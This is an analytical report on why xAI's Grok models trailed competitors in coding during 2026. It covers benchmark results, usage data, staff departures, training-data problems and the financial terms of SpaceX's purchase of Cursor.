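| Coding Index, March | Grok 4.20: 42.2 | Sonnet 4.6: 46.4 | GPT-5.4: 57.2 |
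| Coding Index, May | Grok 4.3: 41.0 | Opus 4.7: 52.5 | GPT-5.5: 59.1 |

In the January row, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52 of the 89 tasks and Grok 4 solved 25. That gap helps explain why Tony Wu expected productivity to suffer when Anthropic cut off xAI's engineers. No Grok model in the table from before March reached 30%.

Grok 4.20 narrowed the gap considerably. It solved 36 tasks, against 52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Grok 4.3 then solved fewer than three more, while OpenAI's best score rose by about eight. On the Coding Index, Grok 4.3 scored slightly below Grok 4.20. With only 89 tasks, luck can easily move a score by five points, so neither of Grok 4.3's small changes means much. But Grok trails the leaders by too much, and too consistently, for luck to explain the gap.

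The engineers' choices didn't show whether Grok or the software around it was at fault. Vals AI's results help answer that, because it ran every model in the same harness, with the same tools and instructions. Grok still came out well behind, so the model itself was weaker. A bad harness may have made things worse for people using Grok at work, but it can't account for these scores.

Coding seems to have been a particular weakness. In March, Grok 4.20 trailed GPT-5.4 by nine points (48 to 57) on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which also covers science, reasoning and office work. On the Coding Index, it trailed by 15. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the next release also suggests that coding was a weakness. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reported a four-point gain on the Intelligence Index over the latest version of Grok 4.20, with the largest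 improvement on GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks in pairs. Even on that test, Grok 4.3's rating implied that it would win only about 17% of comparisons with GPT-5.5.

Grok 4.20 had an advantage in speed and cost. It averaged two minutes and 41 seconds per Terminal-Bench task, the fastest time in Vals AI's table, and cost 15 cents per task. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 15 minutes and cost $1.14. Dividing cost by success rate gives about 37 cents per solved task for Grok 4.20, 55 cents for GPT-5.3 Codex and $1.95 for Opus 4.6.

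Grok 4.3 lost that advantage. Despite its lower token prices, it cost $1.12 per task on the same test, or about $2.58 per solved task, and took more than half an hour per task. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.3 cost about 20% less to run than its predecessor on the general index, so the problem may be specific to long terminal jobs.

Neither table includes Grok Code Fast 1, the one Grok model designed for coding, so there is no independent score for it here. xAI designed it for speed, and it probably wouldn't have changed the top rankings in either table.

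### The seven-month estimate

In mid-March 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a virtual tie for first place and estimated that xAI and Meta were about seven months behind, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors* (2026). He placed the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba about nine months behind, and France's Mistral about a year and a half behind.

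Wildeford's ranking is largely an informed judgment based on benchmarks and press reporting. He also quoted Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw a three-way contest for the lead. Blockchain News (2026) describes a March 13 post by Mollick, apparently the same one, that cited Grok's benchmark results and a report that Meta had delayed its next model.

Musk replied on March 14 that xAI would "catch up this year." He wrote that by 2029 it would be so far ahead that "you'll need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who is in second place," as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*. In the reported parts of his reply, he didn't dispute the seven-month gap, and by promising to catch up he conceded that xAI was behind. Five months later, Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the general index from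 Artificial Analysis (2026).

Wildeford was ranking the companies' AI overall. A rough way to measure the lag in coding is to find when another developer first released a model that beat a given Grok model's Terminal-Bench score. Grok 4.20 scored 40.5% in March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, scored 41.6%, so Grok was a little over five months behind. Grok 4.3 scored 43.5% at the end of April. GPT-5.1, released in mid-November 2025, scored 44.9%, so Grok 4.3 was about five and a half months behind.

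These lags are somewhat shorter than Wildeford's seven months, but they are measured from the day of a new Grok release, when Grok is least behind. The lag then grows by a month for every month without another release. The same method would have given a longer lag in January, when Grok 4 was already half a year old.

A five-month lag also mattered more than usual that winter, because Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had raised the best Terminal-Bench score from about 45% to 58% within two weeks in late November 2025. Grok therefore still lacked the improvement that had led programmers to start trusting agents with harder work.

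The two-month lead that Wildeford gave xAI over the Chinese developers doesn't hold for coding. Z.ai's GLM 5, already out in March, scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench, nine points above Grok 4.20. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on which Cursor had built its own model, tied with Grok 4.20. By June, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all ahead of Grok 4.3 on both tests, or on the one that covered them.

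### How far Grok's use on OpenRouter fell

On the day SpaceX announced its option on Cursor, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) wrote in *A $10 Billion Call Option* that the weekly volume processed by xAI's models on OpenRouter had fallen 90%, from nearly 6 trillion tokens in late 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. He added that Anthropic was processing more than 100 times xAI's volume.

The peak figure is almost certainly too high. xAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* puts the whole service at about 7 trillion tokens a week in December 2025, and Aktagon's *State of AI* (2026) gives more than 1 trillion a day. If Grok had accounted for 6 trillion a week, all the other companies together would have had only one seventh of the traffic. AIgazine reported near the peak that Grok models were processing just over 300 billion tokens a day, or a little more than 2 trillion a week. That was still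 around 30% of everything on OpenRouter, and the three most-used models that day were all versions of Grok.

Tunguz credits his figures to Codesota, a site that collects OpenRouter's public rankings. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), with data captured on April 14, puts xAI at 736 billion tokens over the previous four weeks, or 1.0% of the total. This is close to the 0.6 trillion that Tunguz gives for a single week. Perhaps both of his figures are monthly totals mislabeled as weekly, in which case the 90% fall he reports could be right even though the volumes are wrong.

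Codesota's figure may be too low, because OpenRouter names only the nine largest companies each week and Codesota counts the others as zero. If xAI made the top nine in only one of the four weeks, it could have been processing about 0.6 trillion tokens in each. The fall from a peak of about 2 trillion a week was then somewhere between 70% and 90%.

In Codesota's data, Anthropic processed 9.4 trillion tokens in the four weeks, about 13 times xAI's volume. Its lead is more than a hundredfold only in spending, with 46.3% of the money spent on OpenRouter against 0.3% for xAI. Anthropic's tokens cost $7.95 per million on average, and xAI's cost $0.55.

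### Free and cheap tokens

Free offers inflated the peak but don't account for most of it. xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 free of charge in Cursor, GitHub Copilot and five other coding tools, and Willison was using a free version of Grok 4 Fast through OpenRouter in September 2025. On the day AIgazine counted just over 300 billion tokens, about a quarter of them (78 billion) came from a free version of Grok 4.1 Fast. In another AIgazine snapshot from that period, the free version made up 31% of the Grok 4.1 Fast total.

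The real share of free use was probably higher. TBPN Digest (2025) noted in September that Grok was still free in Cursor and similar tools, so some of the tokens on OpenRouter might come from people who had never actively chosen it. If a company offers Grok free in its coding tool and pays for the tokens itself, OpenRouter would record them as ordinary paid use.

Still, many people did pay. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., December 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. According to Buteau's summary, Grok Code Fast 1 had the largest share among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AIgazine wrote that the analysis left out free trial use. Taking a quarter off the peak leaves about 1.6 trillion tokens a week, well above any estimate for April.

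Price explains more. Grok's popular models were cheap, and TBPN Digest thought they competed more with free-to-download models than with Claude. By spring, several Chinese models were better at a similar price, which gave customers who had chosen Grok because it was cheap little reason to stay. On Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.1 Fast solved 24.7% of tasks at six cents per task, while MiniMax-M2.7 solved 47.2% at seven cents. Codesota found that Chinese developers' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 15% to 52% in a year.

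Even at its peak, Grok's token volume on OpenRouter was poor evidence that it was good at coding. xAGI Labs reported that Anthropic handled around 60% of coding and tool-using requests on OpenRouter while Grok led in total tokens. OpenRouter's figures also overstate xAI's share of usage, because larger customers tend to buy directly from the company that makes the model. TBPN Digest put the direct share of Anthropic's traffic at 95%.

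### Three federal projects out of more than 400

The US government's inventories of its own AI use are another indication of demand. Reuters examined the inventories for 2025 and found more than 400 uses that named a supplier. Three involved Grok or xAI, 234 involved OpenAI's models (including those inside Microsoft Copilot), 33 involved Google's and 26 involved Claude.

Agencies could get Grok for 42 cents each, so cost wasn't the obstacle. But that offer began only in September 2025, so Grok may have had just a few months to appear in that year's inventory, while many agencies already had Copilot as part of their Microsoft software. Many entries also left the supplier blank. The figure of three may be slightly low, though a few more projects would hardly change the comparison. Reuters describes Grok in use or on trial at four agencies: the Office of Personnel Management, the Department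 of Health and Human Services, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission.

The inventory is weak evidence of Grok's coding ability, because the uses that Reuters describes at the first two agencies were drafting documents and posting to social media. Security rules may also have kept some agencies from using Grok, since efforts to get it FedRAMP High, the approval for sensitive government work, were still under way when Reuters published its report in May 2026.

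The count doesn't include the Pentagon, which was probably Grok's most important federal customer. The Pentagon had a $200 million deal with xAI and had added Grok to GenAI.mil, its hub for unclassified AI use. A Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff preferred competitors' tools. The source said people at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, preferred Claude for coding, writing and research, used Gemini for engineering analysis and generally didn't use Grok, which was "just not the best model out there."

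This is the only part of the Reuters report that directly concerns coding, and it comes from one anonymous source. But it resembles what Bloomberg heard about SpaceX's engineers a month earlier from people with no obvious connection to Musk's companies.

Figures from private business are similar. Netskope, which monitors how its corporate customers' staff connect to AI services, told Reuters that two in every 1,000 users were using Grok, down from a peak of five. Grok's users spent less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT's users spent with ChatGPT. These figures mostly reflect chatbot use and don't distinguish programmers from other staff.

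### Coding work outside both measures

By the spring of 2026, Grok was behind Claude and OpenAI's models in both test results and usage. In late 2025, Grok had led usage on OpenRouter even though its models there solved fewer than 30% of Terminal-Bench tasks. The tests were a better guide to quality than usage because price affected them much less.

Neither measure covers Claude Code or Codex as people used them. Vals AI replaced each company's harness with a neutral one, and most Claude Code and Codex customers buy directly from Anthropic and OpenAI, so their tokens don't pass through OpenRouter. If Claude Code and Codex were better harnesses than whatever engineers used with Grok, the gap engineers noticed at work would have been larger than the gap in test scores.

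The tests also consist of short, self-contained tasks that a program can check. An engineer at SpaceX may spend days changing a large private codebase that no model saw in training, and colleagues then have to understand and maintain the result. When xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, it similarly wrote that benchmarks "don't fully reflect the nuances of real-world software engineering." xAI had experienced developers rate the model on everyday tasks during training and reported that they found it fast and reliable, but it published no figures and no comparison with Claude.

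## What did Musk admit, and what had gone wrong at xAI?

In the second week of March 2026, Musk told a conference audience that "Grok is currently behind in coding." He said he was late because he had come from "a giant sort of all-hands on coding," a meeting about what xAI had to do to overtake its competitors. He thought xAI would succeed. Tangermann quotes the remarks from Business Insider in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*, Musk was comparing Grok with competitors from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and xAI aimed to close the gap by mid-2026.

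On March 12, Musk made a broader admission on X, writing that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up," as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. He added that Tesla had once gone through something similar. Two days later, replying to Peter Wildeford's estimate that xAI was seven months behind, he promised that it would "catch up this year." Musk had now set two deadlines within a week, mid-2026 for coding and the end of the year for AI in general. Coding seems to have been Grok's weaker area, so he was promising to fix the harder problem first.

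A month later, on April 17, Musk posted that xAI had "a lot of catching up to do," according to Basenor's *Elon Musk*, a post on a shop's blog for Tesla owners. SpaceX announced its option on Cursor four days later. In July, after the first deadline had passed, he named Anthropic as the leader. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he wrote, "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable," referring to Anthropic's newest models. In August he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind.

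These statements are good evidence that the lag was real, because they were awkward for Musk to make. Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI on January 28, and SpaceX bought xAI days later. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI 'not built right'* (2026) pointed out that Musk had just sold his own investors something he was now describing as broken.

They are much weaker evidence about the cause. "Not built right" could refer to the staff, the software, the training data or how the teams were organized, and Musk didn't specify which in the reported parts of the post. The phrase also suited him while he was replacing much of his staff, since it blamed the company's original design. But he had led xAI from the start, so he was responsible for that design too.

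### The founders leave

News stories differ on the number of founders. Babu (2026), in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*, wrote that 12 co-founders had helped Musk set up the company, which would make 13 with him. Electrek's headline figure, "10 of 12," is based on the same count. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, counted 11 besides Musk.

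The second count, 12 founders including Musk, is right because the departures add up only on that basis. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported on February 11 that half of the founding team, or six people, had left. Three more had left by mid-March, leaving two besides Musk.

Three of those nine had left before 2026, and the other six left within about ten weeks, starting in January. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced his exit on February 10. Tony Wu left the same week, a month after telling staff that losing Claude would push xAI to build its own coding products. Nolan counted at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks.

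Musk responded on February 11 by reorganizing the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He also said the reorganization had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people."

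Toby Pohlen, another xAI founder, left 16 days after taking charge of Macrohard. Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed reports that xAI had then paused the project.

Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang left the same week as Musk's March admissions. Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties, according to two people familiar with the decision who were cited in the Financial Times report that Babu summarized.

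It is odd that Zhang took the blame, because coding may not have been his main job. Babu called him the head of the Imagine team, and Bloomberg wrote that he oversaw image generation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*, machine-translated from Italian and based on the same Financial Times report, calls him the head of pretraining. But The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) says another founder, Manuel Kroiss, led pretraining. Two of the three accounts of Zhang's job therefore support Imagine, though he could have held both posts at different times. If he ran pretraining, Musk was blaming the person responsible for the first and most general stage of building Grok. If he ran Imagine, he must also have had some responsibility for coding, which would suggest that xAI had left its weakest product to someone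 with another large job.

In mid-March, Kroiss and Ross Nordeen were the only founders besides Musk still at xAI. Kroiss told people that month that he was leaving, and Nordeen, whom Business Insider had described as Musk's "right-hand operator," left on Friday, March 27. Business Insider reported both exits, and The Information later wrote that every founder except Musk had gone.

### The review, the cuts and the new hires

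The Financial Times reported on March 13 that Musk had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI. They examined individual employees' work and dismissed several whose work they judged inadequate. Tangermann's headline called these "sweeping layoffs," but Babu's summary mentions only "several" dismissals and gives no total for the cuts.

Musk was also hiring at the time. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two senior leaders at Cursor, joined xAI on March 12, and both confirmed the move on X, according to Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026). They reported directly to Musk, which suggests that he now wanted to supervise coding himself. Both had worked on a successful coding product, experience that xAI clearly lacked. But Cursor had built its own model on Kimi K2.5, so they had not necessarily learned there how to train a leading model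 from scratch.

xAI's recruiters also went back to people the company had previously turned down, often with better financial terms. Musk apologized in public to "many talented people" whom xAI had refused a job or even an interview, and said he was going through the old applications with a colleague.

This is hard to reconcile with Musk's account of the departures. At the February staff meeting, he said they were part of a planned reorganization and that some people suited the early stages of a company better than the later ones. That may be true of some who left. But a company that had planned these departures probably wouldn't have appointed Pohlen to lead one of its four main areas 16 days before he left, or needed its rejected applicants a month after the reorganization.

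Michael Nicolls, an executive from SpaceX's Starlink satellite business, also received a leading role in the AI operation, with the goal of matching Claude. This was more modest than Musk's promise to overtake everyone, but still difficult because Claude was improving faster than Grok that spring.

By May, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok's models had left since the February merger, in addition to the founders. The Information got this count from several people with knowledge of the moves. It includes layoffs, firings and resignations, which the article's opening doesn't break down. AI Productivity's *50+ Engineers Have Left SpaceXAI Since Its February Merger* says more than 50 employees "walked out," which wrongly implies that they all quit. The number is also hard to judge without the size of the team, since losing 50 people would harm a team of 100 far more than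 a team of 1,000.

### Weak training data

The xAI employees who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the training data, and the managers from SpaceX and Tesla focused on the same problem. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they thought data quality was one cause of the delay in coding tools.

Data can hold back a coding model at both stages of training. In pretraining, a model that reads a lot of duplicated or faulty code learns to predict more of it. In post-training, the developer needs thousands of programming tasks, each with a working copy of a project and tests that distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Tests that are too lenient reward code that doesn't work, while overly strict tests deny rewards to code that does. Making good tasks takes a lot of skilled labor, and extra computing power doesn't fix bad ones.

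This explanation fits the test results better than most of the others. Grok 4.20 trailed GPT-5.4 by more on coding than on general ability, as one would expect if its coding data was particularly poor. The explanation also fits the report that xAI trained on Claude's outputs, since a company with plenty of good coding examples has less need for another company's.

Weak training data is still the most convincing technical explanation for Grok's lag in coding, but nobody outside xAI has been able to inspect the data. The reasons to doubt this explanation are mostly about who gave it. Employees under review had a reason to blame data that other teams had produced, and managers who build rockets and cars may not have been the best judges of it. xAI also said it trained Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 on code-heavy text and real pull requests. Those are the right kinds of data, though xAI may have had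 too little or chosen it badly.

### A coding model built for speed

xAI designed Grok Code Fast 1, its only specialized coding model at the time, to be fast and cheap. That made sense in August 2025, when programmers often watched an agent work and lost time if it was slow. But a few months later, agents could finish long jobs unattended, and whether the code worked mattered more than how quickly they wrote it.

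So xAI probably spent its main coding effort of 2025 on a kind of model that was about to matter less. But this can't explain why its full-size models were behind too. Giving them more time per task evidently wasn't enough to close the gap. On Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.20 was very fast, while Grok 4.3 took more than ten times as long per task and did barely better. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

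### A tiny pretraining team and deleted data

The Information reported in June, in an article summarized by The Decoder, that xAI's pretraining team had shrunk to fewer than five people. It also reported that an employee had accidentally deleted critical training data, which caused a delay of two to three weeks.

A team that small would be a serious problem. A few people can monitor a training run, but preparing the next one means collecting and filtering data, testing ideas on small models and checking that the results will hold at full scale. With four people, much of that work has to wait, and each resignation takes away a large share of what the team knows.

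The timing weakens the staff shortage as an explanation for the original lag. It isn't clear when the team was at its smallest, but its leader was leaving only in March. Grok was already far behind in January, when its model dated from the previous July. A shortage of people in the spring could have delayed Grok's recovery but not caused that gap.

The deletion of critical data was at most a minor cause of Grok's five-month lag in coding. It caused a delay of two to three weeks, roughly a tenth of the lag, even if the whole delay fell on a coding model. The lack of a usable backup does suggest careless engineering, which could have caused other, less visible delays.

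### Burnout and management

Researchers told the Financial Times that colleagues were leaving because of Musk's "extremely hardcore" work demands, or because competitors had offered them more. Staff also complained that the upheaval was hurting morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential. The Next Web cited insiders who similarly pointed to burnout and Musk's management style.

This could plausibly have damaged coding in particular. In about a month, Musk made coding a separate area, blamed a founder for its product, sent in outside managers to audit the staff and brought in two new leaders from Cursor. The Decoder also reported that four leaders of Grok's coding work left within months. A new leader usually wants to change at least part of the plan, and engineers have little reason to start work that will take half a year to show results if they expect another change soon.

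Musk's defenders could fairly answer that hard demands don't always ruin technical work, since he has managed SpaceX and Tesla in much the same way and both became leaders in their industries. This argument is weaker for an AI company, because an unhappy researcher can get a similar job across town within days, probably for more money, while someone who wants to build large reusable rockets has far fewer places to go.

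Some people may also have left for reasons that had little to do with Musk. The Information named Meta and the startup Thinking Machines among the companies hiring them, and AI Productivity mentioned a chance for employees to sell their shares, which could have made some rich enough to leave even a well-run company. Burnout plausibly explains many of the exits, and Pohlen's wish for more sleep is consistent with it, but it explains Grok's test scores less directly than the data does.

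### The company's age

Basenor's post on Musk's April admission attributed the gap to the companies' ages. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. A younger company has had less time to collect data, build internal tools and learn from failed training runs, so age must explain some of the gap.

xAI's late start explains little of Grok's lag by 2026. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek also date from 2023, and by June both had models that were better than Grok at coding. Newcomers also have some advantages, because they can read what others have published, hire experienced people and skip methods that failed. A late start should also have held Grok back about equally in everything, but Grok was weakest in coding.

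Grok's lag in coding is better explained by xAI's late start on coding than by its late start as a company. xAI released its first specialized coding model in August 2025 and seems to have made coding one of its main divisions only in February 2026. By then Claude Code was already a large business, and Anthropic had had many months to see where it failed in daily use.

### Did people leave because Grok was behind, or was Grok behind because they left?

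Grok's lag in coding mostly preceded the founders' departures. Three of the eleven founders who left xAI had gone before 2026, and their absence may have hurt. Six more left between January and mid-March, and the last two left after that. The models that did so badly in the January comparison dated from 2025, and most of the eleven were still at xAI when it built them.

The lag led directly to at least one departure, that of Zhang, whom Musk blamed for the coding product. The same dissatisfaction led to the audit and the dismissals that followed, so Grok's weakness probably caused some of the more than 50 exits. It may also have contributed indirectly to others, since talented researchers tend to prefer working on a leading model.

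Losing so many people could still have made the lag last longer. Any such damage would have taken months to appear, because a model released in April reflects decisions made months before. The spring releases, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, were behind by about the same number of months, which shows only that the departures did no obvious damage right away.

The summer releases are a better test, and they suggest that the company could still build models. By August, Grok 4.6 was far ahead of Grok 4.3 on Artificial Analysis' general index. This suggests that the company could replace what it had lost faster than the March headlines implied, but it doesn't show that the departures were harmless, because SpaceX was by then working with Cursor and had hired new people.

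Unstable management could also have caused both the exits and Grok's poor test scores, by producing unhappy staff and bad data. The two would then move together even if neither caused the other. The order of events is consistent with this, as is Musk's statement that xAI was badly built from the start.

### Was xAI short of chips?

A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain Grok's lag in coding, because xAI had more chips for training and running models than almost anyone. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* reported that the company had about 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and planned to reach roughly a million. SpaceX also rented computing power to outside customers, which it is unlikely to have done if its own researchers had needed all of it.

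Anthropic was so short of chips that it became one of those customers, yet its coding model was far better than xAI's. Z.ai was also ahead of Grok, though it has far less data center capacity than xAI.

These comparisons make a general shortage of chips very unlikely. The coding team could still have been short of them, because the same chips were also used to run Grok for its users, generate images and videos, and train general models, and SpaceX has not published how it divided them. If it was, the cause was Musk's priorities and not the size of the data centers. The company could have given its coding researchers more chips quickly, but finding good training data and experienced people would have taken much longer.

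## Was the coding lag the reason for the Cursor deal?

Grok's weakness in coding was probably the main reason SpaceX pursued a coding company in the spring of 2026, but it explains the $60 billion price less well. SpaceX could afford that price because investors valued its shares so highly, and by June it would have owed Cursor $10 billion if it dropped the deal. It also wanted Cursor's users and the records of their work, and it was about to sell shares to the public on the promise that businesses would buy its AI.

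### From borrowed chips to a merger

The two companies were working together before they announced anything. By April, Cursor was training its newest model on tens of thousands of xAI's chips, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by Quartz.

On April 19, SpaceX and Cursor signed an option giving SpaceX the exclusive right to buy Cursor. The date comes from SpaceX's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026), which includes the full merger agreement. The companies signed a separate agreement on computing power the same day, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* SpaceX made the deal public on April 21, minutes before the New York Times reported a purchase at $50 billion, a figure the Times revised after SpaceX's post.

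SpaceX could still walk away at that point. It had exercised the option by June 16, when the companies signed a binding merger agreement. SpaceX's shares had begun trading four days earlier. Cursor's shareholders were to receive $60 billion in SpaceX shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before closing. The higher that price, the fewer shares SpaceX would have to issue. It would have issued about 444 million shares at the offering price of $135, and about 284 million at the $211 reached on June 16.

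The purchase closed on August 14, when Cursor (2026) announced that it was part of SpaceX. Grok 4.6 had come out two days earlier, and Cursor presented it as an early result of the partnership.

### Was the $10 billion a fee for work or a breakup fee?

SpaceX announced in April that it would either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) and The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* also described the $10 billion as payment for the collaboration. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*, citing The Information, called it a breakup fee, which a buyer owes if it abandons a deal. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported a termination fee of $1.5 billion.

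Each account was partly right. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of the company's prospectus, split the $10 billion into a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee." Cursor would get both if SpaceX gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the option agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it. Tully's *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* (2026) accurately described the total as breakup and service fees combined.

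So 85% of the money was officially pay for services, but SpaceX would owe it only if the purchase fell through. The June merger agreement makes the services label even harder to take literally. SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it broke the agreement or failed to close, but only $4 billion if competition law stopped the deal. In both cases, 85% counted as deferred pay for Cursor's services, which comes to $8.5 billion or $3.4 billion. Cursor could have done the same work in either case, and a real price for that work wouldn't drop by $5.1 billion because of a regulator's decision.

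In practice, the $10 billion was a breakup fee. The services label may have had a legal purpose, since courts can refuse to enforce a fee that looks like a penalty. The full $10 billion is a sixth of the purchase price, while $1.5 billion is 2.5%.

### When buying beats walking away

The fee changed the sums for SpaceX. If Cursor is worth V billion dollars to SpaceX, buying it brings a gain of V − 60, while walking away brings a loss of 10. Buying is better whenever V − 60 is greater than −10, which means whenever V is greater than 50. If SpaceX thought Cursor was worth $55 billion, for example, it would lose $5 billion by buying and $10 billion by walking away. (This assumes that it would keep the benefit of the work already done in either case.)

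Tunguz described the $10 billion as the price of a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder of an ordinary call option pays for it whether or not they use it, so they should use it only if the asset is worth more than the fixed price, here $60 billion. But SpaceX owed the $10 billion only if it didn't buy Cursor, so it should buy if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion.

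Private investors were already close to valuing Cursor at that level. Cursor was worth $2.5 billion at the start of 2025. In November it raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion, including the new money. (The Decoder's figure of $27 billion appears to exclude that money.) By April it was negotiating to raise another $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. SpaceX's price was therefore about double Cursor's last completed valuation, but at most 20% above the one under negotiation.

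If those investors were right, Cursor was worth buying even if it did nothing for Grok. But the funding round never closed, so it is weaker evidence of Cursor's value than a completed round would be. The price was also high relative to Cursor's sales. *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note by Granda (2026) for the research firm PitchBook, put it at 30 times annualized revenue.

The cost to SpaceX's shareholders depended on what SpaceX was worth. It had no market price in April, so the first two rows below use the value set in the February merger and the rumored listing value that Granda reported. The value at the offering price is calculated from the June 16 share price and market value that Soni and Sophia reported in *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*.

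| Valuation of SpaceX | Amount | $60 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| February merger, latest known in April | $1.25 trillion | 4.8% |
| Rumored in April for the listing | $2 trillion | 3.0% |
| June 12, at the offering price | about $1.8 trillion | 3.4% |
| June 16, before that day's rise | $2.53 trillion | 2.4% |

By June, SpaceX's owners had to give up about half as large a share of the company to buy Cursor as they would have at the February valuation. Walking away had also become less attractive. Once SpaceX was public, it had to pay the $10 billion fee for doing so in cash, which was more than an eighth of the roughly $75 billion it had just raised, whereas it could buy Cursor entirely with new shares.

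Paying in shares is even cheaper if the buyer thinks they are overpriced. If SpaceX's shares were worth 20% less than their market price, $60 billion of them would cost existing shareholders $48 billion, and Cursor would need to be worth only $38 billion to justify the purchase.

The June decision is therefore weak evidence of motive, because SpaceX might have bought Cursor even if it had lost interest in using it to improve Grok. Granda had expected the purchase to depend on whether Cursor could train a first-rate coding model on SpaceX's chips. SpaceX went ahead before releasing any model the two had trained together. It may have seen good results internally, but it didn't need them to justify the purchase, because the alternative was a $10 billion fee.

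The April decision is better evidence of the reason for the deal, because SpaceX committed to one of two very large payments before it had any obligation to pay Cursor.

### Repairing Grok's coding

SpaceX said in its April post that it aimed to create "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI," Bloomberg reported. Its prospectus also mentioned improving Grok. SpaceX didn't concede in either statement that Grok was behind, but Granda called the deal "a clear admission" that xAI was well behind the leading labs. Granda argued that if SpaceX's own AI had been competitive, it wouldn't have needed to pay an outside team to train coding models on its machines. Dina (2026) also described the deal's logic as "catch-up" in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*.

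Granda's argument isn't conclusive by itself, because a company with an excellent model might still buy Cursor to gain its customers. It is much more persuasive given that Musk had publicly admitted the lag and hired two of Cursor's leaders in the previous six weeks. The option to buy Cursor looks like the next step in the same effort to catch up.

On the day SpaceX announced that the purchase was complete, Musk called into a company-wide video meeting and told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. His choice to raise the lag in his first address to them suggests that it mattered to the deal. But he was speaking almost four months after the option, to people he needed to motivate, and he was describing a problem rather than explaining why SpaceX bought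 the company.

The biggest problem with this explanation is that SpaceX didn't need to own Cursor to get its help. The computing agreement already covered joint work on Grok and possibly on new models. A services contract would have cost far less than $60 billion, if Cursor had been willing to sign one.

Ownership did give SpaceX a firmer hold on Cursor's engineers. Before the merger agreement, some Cursor employees who held shares signed "revest" agreements. Benzinga says companies commonly use these to keep key people after an acquisition, by tying their shares or pay to continued service. SpaceX had an obvious reason to want them after so many departures from xAI. But because such agreements are common in startup acquisitions, they don't show that SpaceX valued the team above everything else.

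### Developers and the records of their work

SpaceX told investors that programmers' daily use of Cursor produces "valuable developer interaction data," including their requests, rounds of revision and decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX expected this data to improve the training of its models, including Grok.

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to write code that logs a user out on every device whenever the password changes. The model edits three files. The programmer accepts two of the edits, rewrites the third and runs the tests. A record of this session could include the request, the original code, the model's edits and the version the programmer kept.

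A developer can train a coding model on such a record in several ways. It can train the model to produce the version the programmer kept, given the request and the original code. It can also pair the rejected edit with the rewrite and train the model to favor the rewrite. With enough of these decisions, it can train a separate model to predict whether a programmer would accept an edit, and use the predictions as a reward. This helps with qualities such as readability, which tests can't measure. The developer can also turn the request, the code and the tests into a practice task for the model to attempt many times.

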